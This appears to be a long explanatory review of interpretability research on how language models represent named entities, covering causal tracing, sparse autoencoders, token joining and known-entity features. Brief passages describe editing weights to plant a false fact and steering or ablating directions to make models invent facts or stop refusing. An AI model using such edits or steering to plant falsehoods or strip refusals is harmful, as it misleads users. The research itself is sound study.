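# Do AI Systems Have Stable Concepts of Individual Entities, or Recognise Them Afresh in Context?

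## What would it mean for a model to have a stable concept of an entity?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it will continue. After training on enough text, it can answer questions about many individual things: where Barack Obama was born, which river runs through Paris, what colour the Golden Gate Bridge is. Researchers call these individual things *entities*, to distinguish them from kinds of thing, such as presidents, rivers and bridges. A *mention* is one occurrence in a text of words that refer to an entity.

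Correct answers about an entity don't show what inside the network corresponds to it. When a model reads Obama's name in two unrelated texts, it may arrive at the same internal concept of him both times. Or it may work out from the surrounding words whom each text is about, without forming anything that the two occasions share. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, has tools relevant to this question, but using them requires a definition of a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. It adds that a network may need context to settle which concept a word expresses ("bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river), but the concept of a financial institution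 stays much the same from one sentence to the next. A model can therefore use context to recognise whom a name refers to and still have a stable concept of that person, as long as it arrives at the same concept each time.

### How a transformer processes text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common name may be a single token, while a rare one may take four or five. The network then looks up a vector for each token, a list of typically several thousand numbers, in a table learned during training. Each token position has its own *residual stream*, which starts as this vector and runs through all the layers of the network.

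Every layer adds to the stream in two steps, first through an attention block and then through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), also known as a feed-forward block. If h is the content of the stream, the update at layer ℓ is

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

At any depth, then, the stream equals the initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it (leaving aside some rescaling). This additive design lets researchers ask which component contributed what.

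Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value, all short vectors, at every position. The more closely the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the other position's value the head adds to the stream. A head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. In a text that begins "Obama, a port on the Sea of Japan", the state at the first word therefore cannot reflect the later words that show which Obama is meant, and any correction has to happen at later positions.

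The MLP works on each position separately. In the basic design, each of its neurons has a set of input weights w, a threshold term b and an output vector v. The neuron computes an activation a = σ(w·h + b), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and then adds a·v to the stream. Each neuron thus detects one pattern and contributes one fixed vector, scaled by its activation. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve factual knowledge. An *entity cell*, an MLP neuron that responds to a single person or place and gives access to what the model knows about it, would be the most concentrated form of such retrieval.

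After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the new position.

### What lasts, and for how long

The model uses three kinds of numbers, which last for very different lengths of time. Training sets the weights, which include the lookup table, the attention matrices and the w, b and v of every neuron. The weights then stay the same for every user and conversation until the developer trains the model further.

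Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. The software usually keeps a small part of them, the keys and values of the tokens already processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for later tokens. This cache belongs to one context, though an operator may keep it for a while to serve another request that opens with exactly the same text, which saves time and does not change the answer. All other activations are discarded after the token is processed. Chat products that appear to remember a user from last week typically put saved notes back into the context, where the network processes them like any other text.

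On Monday, someone asks a model, "Where was Barack Obama born?" On Tuesday, another person gives the same model an article about publishing, which says that presidential memoirs rarely sell but that Obama's did. If the tokenizer splits the surname the same way, the network looks up the same initial vector on both days. The representations then diverge from the first attention layer onwards. On Monday, the attention heads can bring in the forename from the previous position. On Tuesday there is no forename, but they can bring in information from "presidential" and "memoirs". The MLP neurons in the layers above respond to the combined information, and perhaps many of the same neurons respond on both days, or perhaps only a few. On Monday, later positions then draw on the state at the name, and the model produces "Honolulu".

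If a model reads about Obama in one conversation on Monday and another on Tuesday, none of Monday's activations exist on Tuesday. Whatever the model's two internal states have in common must come from the weights, which are identical, or from something the two texts share. A stable concept of Obama must therefore be a pattern of activation that the fixed weights reliably reproduce whenever a suitable mention appears, not one that stays active between conversations. Similarly, a pocket calculator holds no list of square roots but shows the same digits for the square root of two every time. "Stored" and "recomputed" are therefore not strict opposites, since the weights store the means of recomputing the pattern.

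The physicist Rhee makes the same point in algebra in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026). If a layer computes an output y from an input x by y = Wx, the derivative of the output number y(i) with respect to the input number x(j) is the weight W(i,j). Each weight is therefore a sensitivity, which sets how strongly one number affects another. No single weight stands for "Paris" or "capital". On Rhee's account, training spreads the relation between Paris, capital and France over many weights, and the network applies them to every input by the same operations.

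Proponents of both views have to accept these sensitivities, but they interpret them differently. According to the stable-concept view, the weights map many different mentions of Obama to one state, which the rest of the network then uses. According to the recognition-in-context view, the weights store many associations, each text activates the ones that fit, and the resulting states are only as similar as the texts are.

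### Five tests of stability

Two whole residual-stream vectors taken from different texts will hardly ever be equal, because the stream also carries grammar, topic and position. We therefore have to compare parts of the state: a single neuron, a group of neurons or a *feature*, which is a direction or other pattern in activations that researchers interpret as standing for something. If φ is such a direction, the product φ·h measures how strongly it is present in the state h. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

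*Invariance* means that different mentions of one entity produce the same state. "Barack Obama", "Obama", "the 44th president" and his name in Cyrillic share few or no tokens, so a common state would be evidence that the network represents more than the spelling. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) provides some encouraging evidence for kinds of object. Models were given descriptions of objects and asked for the matching word, and they inferred the right concept fairly consistently when the wording varied. Individuals are harder, because many descriptions that fit Obama also fit other people.

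*Selectivity* means that other entities produce a different state. The informative comparisons are with near neighbours, such as Michelle Obama, Joe Biden or the Japanese port of Obama. A neuron that responds to every American president could be mistaken for an Obama neuron if the experimenter compared Obama only with fruit. Neither invariance nor selectivity is much evidence of a stable concept on its own, because a network could be perfectly invariant by producing the same state for everything, or perfectly selective by producing a new state for every occurrence.

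*Causal use* means that the model relies on the state to produce its output. Information can be present in the activations without any later layer using it.

*Generality* means that the model uses the same state to answer different questions about an entity, for example about Obama's birthplace, his wife, his party and his books. A network could in principle answer each type of question reliably from a separate stored response, with nothing connecting those responses.

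The state has *constancy* if it keeps its meaning as the context grows. Researchers could test this by comparing the state on the first page of a long text with the state on the fiftieth, or by adding a story in which Obama is the name of the narrator's dog.

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed similar criteria for related notions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) offers accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as conditions for saying that a model has beliefs, and treats coherence and uniformity as matters of degree. The five tests above are also best treated as matters of degree. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two conditions that Harding proposed in 2023: the activations must carry information about something, and the system must use that information to perform a particular task. It objects that claims about representation explain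 less when they are tied to one task at a time. This objection is a good reason to test generality separately from causal use. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) applies a stricter standard. It found an internal pattern that predicts how a model will judge coherent and incoherent sentences, but does not call the pattern a "concept" until further work shows that it generalises, holds up across domains and models, and plays a causal role in the judgement.

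The tests can come apart, and most of the interest lies in the mixed results.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| All five tests hold for many entities | A stable concept; context helps the network to reach it |
| Invariance fails, but the model answers correctly from every kind of mention | Recognition in context; the answers come from states that differ from text to text |
| Invariance and selectivity hold, causal use fails | Neither view so far; the answers come by some other route |
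| Invariance, selectivity and causal use hold, generality fails | A set of separate associations, each stable for its own type of question |
| Everything holds in short texts, constancy fails in long ones | A stored starting point that the context can overwrite |

The result also depends on which layer a researcher measures. The initial vector for "44th" differs from the one for "Obama", so no model is invariant at the bottom of the network. If the representations of descriptions and names converge at all, they do so higher up, after attention has combined the words.

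The answer may also differ from one entity to another. Training texts mention Obama very often and most local councillors hardly ever. If a character appears only in the model's current input, the weights can't hold a concept of that individual, so the model depends on *binding*, the linking of an entity to its attributes within one context.

### The tools that researchers use

A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property, such as whether the text at a given position refers to Obama. If the probe succeeds on texts it wasn't trained on, the information is present in the activations and easy to extract. A probe alone cannot show whether the network uses that information.

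A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is useful when researchers do not know in advance what to look for. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few of them. Its training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z lists how strongly each feature is active and D(z) is the reconstruction of h. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Researchers then infer what a feature stands for from the texts on which it is most active.

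In *ablation*, the researcher sets a neuron or feature to zero, or to its average value, and observes which outputs get worse. If the model can no longer give Obama's birthplace but can still give Angela Merkel's, the component was necessary only for the answer about Obama. Repeating the ablation with several rewordings of the question shows whether the effect depends on the phrasing.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Take the prompts "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and "Angela Merkel was born in the city of". The researcher saves the state at Merkel's surname, puts it in place of the state at Obama's, and looks at whether the answer moves from Honolulu towards Hamburg. With M as a measure of the preference for Hamburg, the usual score is

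recovery = (M(patched) − M(Obama run)) / (M(Merkel run) − M(Obama run))

A score near 1 means the state carried over most of what made the difference, and a score near 0 means it carried over little. Barez and colleagues caution that the score can also fall well outside this range, which makes it harder to interpret.

*Steering* adds a vector to the model's activations, or increases a feature's activation, while the model processes some other text. If increasing a supposed Obama feature makes the model mention Obama in answers about cooking, the feature affects the output, but this does not show that it is the whole representation of Obama. Similarly, Barez and colleagues note that finding a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests does not rule out other structures that also control refusal.

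### An individual or a bundle of descriptions

A state that passes all five tests for Obama might stand for an individual, but it might still be a combination of descriptions (American president, Democrat, born in Hawaii, husband of Michelle) that happens to fit one man.

Philosophers of language have argued over the corresponding question about names for more than a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Stuart Mill with the commonsense view that a name contributes only its bearer to the meaning of a sentence. Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference from its sense, so "Obama" and "the 44th president" have the same reference but different senses. Later philosophers took a name to stand for a cluster of descriptions, most of which its bearer must satisfy. *Kripke's attack on descriptivism* (Speaks 2005) divides Saul Kripke's case against this view into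 a modal, a semantic and an epistemic argument. According to the modal argument, a name refers to the same person even in hypothetical situations where the description fits someone else. If John McCain had won the 2008 election, for example, he would have been the 44th president, but he would not have been Obama.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) draws on the idea of a mental file, which offers a concept that is more than a list. A thinker keeps a file on one object over time and adds whatever information comes from that object. Files can lose entries, merge and split. In a language model, the closest equivalent would have a fixed part that the weights reproduce and a temporary part that the current text supplies.

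Rhee, by contrast, argues that a word refers through a *referential profile* rather than a single link to an object. The profile is a structured set of descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections through which the word converges on an entity. A sentence about capitals uses one part of the profile for "Paris", a sentence about the Louvre uses another, and "Paris, Texas" uses a rival profile. A model acquires such profiles from human writing, and context selects among them. Rhee concludes that a profile in a finite network must be a distributed, context-sensitive pattern rather than a single neuron or coordinate.

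That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. There are far more entities than dimensions in the residual stream, so not every entity can have its own coordinate, but some might. Knowledge could also be spread over many weights while a single neuron gives access to it, and only measurement can settle either point.

The deeper objection concerns whether any profile can determine which individual a name stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student, Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantive belief fits Gödel. The word's history in Luke's speech community determines what it refers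 to, rather than the descriptions in his head. Rhee accepts this argument but replies that a chain of past uses does not explain how a system selects the right information in context.

Both can be right, because they answer different questions. One question is whom a name refers to, which may depend on history that no measurement of activations will reveal. The other is which entities a model's internal states distinguish. Researchers can test this by experiment, and Luke's case suggests how. A researcher could train a model on texts that make the same claims about two people, then check whether the model's states for them differ in a way that the model uses. If the states do not differ, the model has a bundle of descriptions. If they do, the difference may come only from the spelling of the two names, so the researcher would also have to give each person several names and check whether they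 all lead to the same state.

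## What happens inside a language model when it reads a familiar name?

To compare a model's states for two mentions of the same person, researchers first need to know where in the network to look. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups worked out roughly how models process prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models complete with "Seattle". Early layers join the pieces of the name into one unit at its last token, and MLP layers add information about the Space Needle at the same position. In later layers, attention heads carry the answer to the end of the prompt, where the network makes its prediction. Most of the experiments used models with one to nine billion parameters, and later work has revised parts of this account.

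### Joining the pieces of a name

Most names reach the network in pieces. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found that one common tokenizer split 87% of the names in a standard labelled dataset into two or more tokens, with a median of three. These tokens may not mean anything by themselves. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four.

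Because attention only reaches backwards, the last piece of a name is normally the first position where the network has the whole name. At "Space", the text could still be about a space station or the film *Space Jam*, so the network can't identify the tower in Seattle until "Needle". Some names can be identified earlier. After "The", "E" and "iff", for example, a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower.

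In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested how much information about a name's individual tokens remains at its last token. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify, from the state at one position, the token there or a token up to three places back. They then applied the probes to prompts about known subjects, all of which the model had completed correctly (5,063 prompts for Llama-2-7b). At the last token of the subject, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Accuracy did not fall this way at other tokens in the prompts, including the earlier tokens of the names. Feucht and colleagues call this *erasure* and suggest that the network overwrites "Star" and "Wars" as it forms a representation of *Star Wars*. They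 found the same pattern in names in Wikipedia articles and in ordinary words of several tokens.

The pattern is clear on average but unreliable for any particular word. The team used erasure to look for token sequences that Llama-2-7b treats as single units, and the method returned about 1,800 from 500 Wikipedia articles. Just under half were real words or names, and the list contained fewer than 2% of the articles' multi-token words. The experiments covered only entities familiar to the models, so they don't show whether erasure also happens for invented names.

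Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model's state at the last token of an ordinary word represents the whole word. They took 10,000 English words that Llama2-7B receives as two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens while keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A simple classifier that used the state at the last token to tell words from nonwords was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words it reached only 61%, so the distinction depends on the word being complete. They then inserted the last token's state, a single vector, into a prompt for repeating a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the right word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with the state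 from every layer.

These results suggest that "erasure" is too strong a word. In Llama-2-7b, linear probes can no longer reliably identify a word's separate tokens from the hidden state at its last token, yet the model can often regenerate those tokens from the same state. Information about the tokens must therefore survive in some form, perhaps only as the identity of the word, which later layers can convert back into tokens.

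Kaplan and colleagues also found that in the first two layers, the last piece of a word draws more heavily on the preceding tokens than a single-token word does, while in later layers it draws on them less. For 85% of the words, an MLP layer wrote an update that favoured the whole word before the word became readable in the residual stream. The MLPs therefore seem to look the word up, using the pieces that attention has gathered. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching on Llama2-7B and found that the model joins the pieces of English words at layer 1, in two stages. Attention first brings a signal from each earlier piece to the last one, through intermediate positions if necessary, and the MLP then combines it with the last piece's own vector. Their probe predicts from early activations alone whether the joining has succeeded, scoring between 0.94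 and 0.97 depending on how much context the model has, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Morand and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state at a name's last token holds the whole name. They gave that state to the model with a short learned prompt for writing the name out, and their best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. Phi-2, one of the best models, reproduced only 9% of arbitrary three-token sequences in the same test, so the ability isn't a general skill at recalling recent tokens. When it could copy from the original text, Phi-2 reproduced 93% of the names. Morand and colleagues conclude that a name's last token does not in general hold the entire name, and that earlier researchers were wrong to assume it does.

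That conclusion is fair for spelling, but it is weaker as a claim about which entity the state represents. The scoring would count "New York City" as a failure if the original text had "NYC", and most of the actual failures were close in meaning to the right name. Morand and colleagues also found that a name's frequency in training text affected success more than its number of tokens. This finding matters more for the question of stored concepts, because a learned inventory of names would produce it, while a general procedure for combining tokens should struggle with long names whether or not they are famous.

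### Tracing a fact back to the name

The attention to last tokens goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, three times on each factual prompt. In the first run they saved every hidden state. In the second they added random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, at three times the vectors' normal spread, which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third they added the same noise but put back one saved state, at one layer and one position. With P as the probability that the model gives to the right answer,

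total effect = P(clean) − P(noisy)

indirect effect = P(noisy, one state restored) − P(noisy)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring last-layer states near the end of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected just before a prediction. Surprisingly, so did restoring states at the last token of the subject, where a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came through the MLPs. Restoring only an MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

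A further experiment showed that an intact name in the lowest layers is of little use until the MLPs in the middle layers have processed it. Meng and colleagues again restored a clean state at the subject, but this time held the MLPs at that position to their noisy outputs. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while the effect of clean states higher up depended little on the MLPs. Other routes could also contribute a lot, since on average no single state recovered even half of what the noise had removed.

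The team then tried to change facts by editing an MLP's weights. They treated W, the MLP's output matrix, as a store in which each key vector k retrieves a value vector v, so that Wk ≈ v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they computed a key k* for the tower and a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", then looked for the matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk* = v* while disturbing other entries as little as possible. The solution is

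Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises how keys vary over ordinary text and Λ is proportional to the gap between v* and what the old matrix returned. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, 99.8% of the edits took hold.

The success of the edits does not prove that facts are stored in the edited MLPs. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% on the same measure, and Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing weights far from where tracing locates a fact can also change it. Causal tracing is still good evidence that the state at a name's last token matters for the answer.

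### What the layers add to a name

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined what the state at a name's last token contains. The study used GPT-2 in the same size and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, with about 1,200 prompts that each model had answered correctly. The researchers applied the network's final conversion step to intermediate states, as if each state were about to produce a prediction, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. These included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony", "Stark" and "armor" for "Iron Man", and "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws" for the quarterback Joe Montana.

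To measure this, Geva and colleagues collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, removed common words, and counted how many of the 50 tokens appeared among the remaining words. At the subject's last token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above other positions in the prompt. The initial vectors of the name's tokens had far lower shares. In GPT-2, the best of them averaged 19.3%, and the mean of a name's vectors scored 4.1%. The network therefore adds most of this information while it processes the name. They call this process *subject enrichment*.

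They found its source by cancelling updates at the subject's last token, ten layers at a time. Cancelling the early MLP updates lowered the share of related tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. Meng and colleagues had emphasised the middle layers, but this result showed that part of the process happens in earlier ones.

Enrichment is evidence that a state carries information about a subject, but that information may also fit other subjects. The measure counts any word that occurs near the subject on Wikipedia, so a state that stood for "American football in the 1980s" would score well for Joe Montana. The tokens read from GPT-2's state for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Such a state carries broad information about region and politics but would do poorly on the selectivity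 test. Geva and colleagues also caution that reading intermediate states through the final conversion step is only an approximation, especially in early layers.

### Carrying the answer to the end of the prompt

The model has to produce the requested attribute at a different position from the name. Geva and colleagues traced how information moves between positions by blocking attention from the last position to chosen earlier ones. They set the attention scores to minus infinity, which reduces the attention weights to zero, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking access to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by", for example), cut it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers for these words came earlier. The last position therefore receives information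 about the relation first, then information about the name.

Attention also does more than copy. The researchers counted an extraction whenever an attention update at the last position had the final answer as its top-scoring token. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. In the state at the name, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, and attention raised it to first place. When the researchers gave attention the name's state from an early layer, before enrichment, extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

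Attention heads may themselves store some of the associations between a name and facts about its bearer. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a token of the name to the answer. This complicates the idea that the model stores a file on each entity. If the heads hold some of the associations, the model partly uses the state at the name to look up information stored elsewhere, and much of what it can output about Joe Montana will not be in the state at his name.

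Work on newer models has supported the general sequence. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar circuit for songs, films, cities and basketball players in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Early attention heads merge the name into its last token, and later heads extract the attributes. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argued that recall uses several separate mechanisms whose contributions add up, rather than a single path.

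How much MLPs and attention each contribute to recalling facts depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared model families by intervening on each type of module. Early MLPs were central in GPT-type models, as Meng and Geva had found, but in models based on Qwen's design the factual associations were concentrated more in attention. However, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found their clearest evidence for entity cells among the early MLP neurons of Qwen2.5-7B. Both findings could hold if an early neuron identifies the entity and attention supplies most of the facts, but nobody has shown that this happens.

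### How much the lookup depends on the preceding text

The evidence so far shows that a network builds a rich internal state when it reads a name, but not whether it builds the same state each time. Some of the same experiments are relevant to this question because they varied or removed the text before the name.

In a series of posts beginning with *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied a single kind of fact, the sport that an athlete plays. The team took five MLP layers out of a pretrained model and gave them only a sum of vectors for the raw tokens of the athlete's name, with no sentence around it. From the layers' output, the team could read the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. They concluded that the lookup of a subject depends little on the text before it. They had also hoped to explain how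 the neurons carry out the lookup, but by their own account they mostly failed.

Meng and colleagues had already accounted for context when they computed the key for an edit. Because the state at the subject's last token varied with the preceding words, they generated 50 random openings of two to ten tokens, placed the subject after each one, and averaged the results. The variation between keys was small enough for the MLP to respond to them in the same way, since a single averaged key was enough to insert a fact that the model then recalled in other wordings. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found that Llama2-7B recovered split words slightly less often when they removed the 100 tokens of preceding text, though the trend over the layers was the same.

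A model therefore appears to recognise a familiar name mostly from the name's own tokens, with the preceding text adjusting the result. However, these tests favour such a result because most of their names and words have one dominant meaning. "Michael Jordan" is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known computer scientist. If the lookup ignores everything before the name, it will retrieve the basketball player or a mixture of the two, and later layers will have to correct it. The sport task is also narrow, because a model's internal state can show that someone plays baseball without showing which player he is.

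### How a model signals that it knows a name

Lookup fails for some names. A useful model should detect these failures, since otherwise it will complete a sentence about a nonexistent athlete as confidently as one about LeBron James. Ferrando and colleagues looked in Gemma 2 for a signal that distinguishes known entities from unknown ones. They took players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model about their attributes. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they excluded the rest.

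They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the state at the last token of each name. For each feature, they computed the fraction of known entities on which it was active and the fraction of unknown ones, and took the difference:

separation = f(known) − f(unknown)

A feature that fires on every known entity and no unknown one scores 1. To find features that work for all kinds of entity, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers, and scores in the 2-billion-parameter model peaked around layer 9.

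One known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "LeBron James", "San Francisco", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". An unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "Wilson Brown", "Anthon", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". "Wilson" and "Brown" are both common names, and the words in "20 Angry Men" are all ordinary, so the unknown-entity feature can't simply be reacting to rare tokens. It must depend on the combination, which the network has only after joining the tokens. The team also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were more active on these titles, and the known-entity features were less active.

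The signal affects whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, adding the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens closing the question. The model refused to answer almost every time. The same intervention also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B.

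These additions were about twice as long as the residual-stream vector itself, so they put the model in a state it would hardly reach on its own. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the team altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the unknown-entity direction. Refusals dropped sharply, which suggests that the chat model normally uses this direction when it declines to answer. The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, before its developers taught it to refuse, so chat training apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

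Ferrando and colleagues also found a way the signal could affect recall. The heads that extract attributes attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to a name, even a famous one, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, the same interventions had only a modest effect, and the unaltered model tended to say "yes" even for unknown entities. The signal has more influence on whether the model answers a question than on what it reports about its own knowledge.

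### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million learned features, then graphed how features raised or lowered one another's activity on a given prompt. The graphs describe this replacement model, which only approximates the original, so the team tested the main links by changing the features' strength in the original.

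The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model does not recognise the name, and in the assistant chat format it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. When the researchers removed the chat format and gave it the start of a sentence, it completed it with "Pickleball".

The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any chat between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate it, and these too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. For Michael Jordan, a group of features related to him activates features for known entities and known answers. These suppress both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, and Haiku then replies "Basketball".

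Interventions mostly confirmed the account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The exception was that strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had made Gemma refuse in a comparable case. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

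The signal can also be wrong about whether the model can answer a particular question. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which made it less likely to decline, but could not recall any of his papers. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that is more closely related to the answer than to the name. Just before the model responds, this feature helps distinguish questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary text, the feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or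 unknown information.

### Familiarity or a concept of the individual

Recognising a name does not require a concept of its bearer. A spell-checker accepts "Paris" and rejects "Parsi" because only "Paris" is on its word list, but it has no information about the city. A language model's known-entity features could work in much the same way.

These features seem to signal familiarity and little more. Ferrando and colleagues chose features that respond alike to players, films, cities and songs, so they fail the selectivity test by design. The effect of strengthening such features also supports this reading. A feature that carried a concept of Michael Jordan should push the model towards basketball when added to a prompt about Batkin. The known-answer features in Haiku instead made it answer with an arbitrary sport, without supplying a concept of any particular person.

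Gemma's unknown-entity feature activates on "Michael Joordan", though a human reader would see a typing error and think of the basketball player. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama2-7B matched about 40% of misspelt words to the correct word at its best layer, so models can sometimes repair spelling errors. This single example can't show whether Gemma failed to repair the name or identified Jordan while still registering the odd spelling.

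In Haiku, the features that suppress the refusal receive their input from the group of Jordan-related features, which are far more specific. That group is a better candidate for a concept of the individual, but Lindsey and colleagues assembled it by hand from features active on one prompt about his sport. They did not check whether the same features respond to his nickname or to a description of him, or whether the model uses them to answer questions about where he was born.

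## Do different mentions of one entity lead to the same internal state?

"Georgia" is the name of both a country in the Caucasus and an American state. Both meanings start from the same initial vector in a language model, so the model can be selective only if its later layers produce a different state for each. "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" are two names for one basketball team. Because these names start from different vectors, the model can be invariant only if its later layers make their states converge.

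Spelling doesn't solve either problem. The topic of the text helps distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the state, since articles about Tbilisi and Atlanta use different words. It helps less with the team, because most basketball articles are about other teams.

### How much a word's vector changes with its context

Older language software gave each word a single fixed vector, called a static embedding, so both Georgias had the same one. ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, released in 2018 and 2019, compute a new vector for each occurrence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much these vectors vary by calculating the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences, for words that appeared in at least five contexts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

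The raw average is misleading, because the vectors in these models crowd into a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, even two random words have a similarity close to 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words:

adjusted self-similarity = mean cosine(same word, different sentences) − mean cosine(random words)

The result fell towards the upper layers in all three models, almost to zero in GPT-2's last layer. After a similar correction, a single fixed vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors in every layer. Words such as "the" and "of" have few meanings but varied most, so the variation must come largely from the variety of sentences they occur in. Ethayarajh concluded that the models do not simply choose from a finite list of word senses.

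These results seem to count against stable concepts, but they describe the whole vector, and a constant part of it could matter even if it accounts for little of the variance. Ethayarajh found some evidence of this in BERT's first layer. The main direction shared by a word's vectors there, used as a static embedding, outperformed two standard sets of static embeddings on six of nine benchmarks of word meaning.

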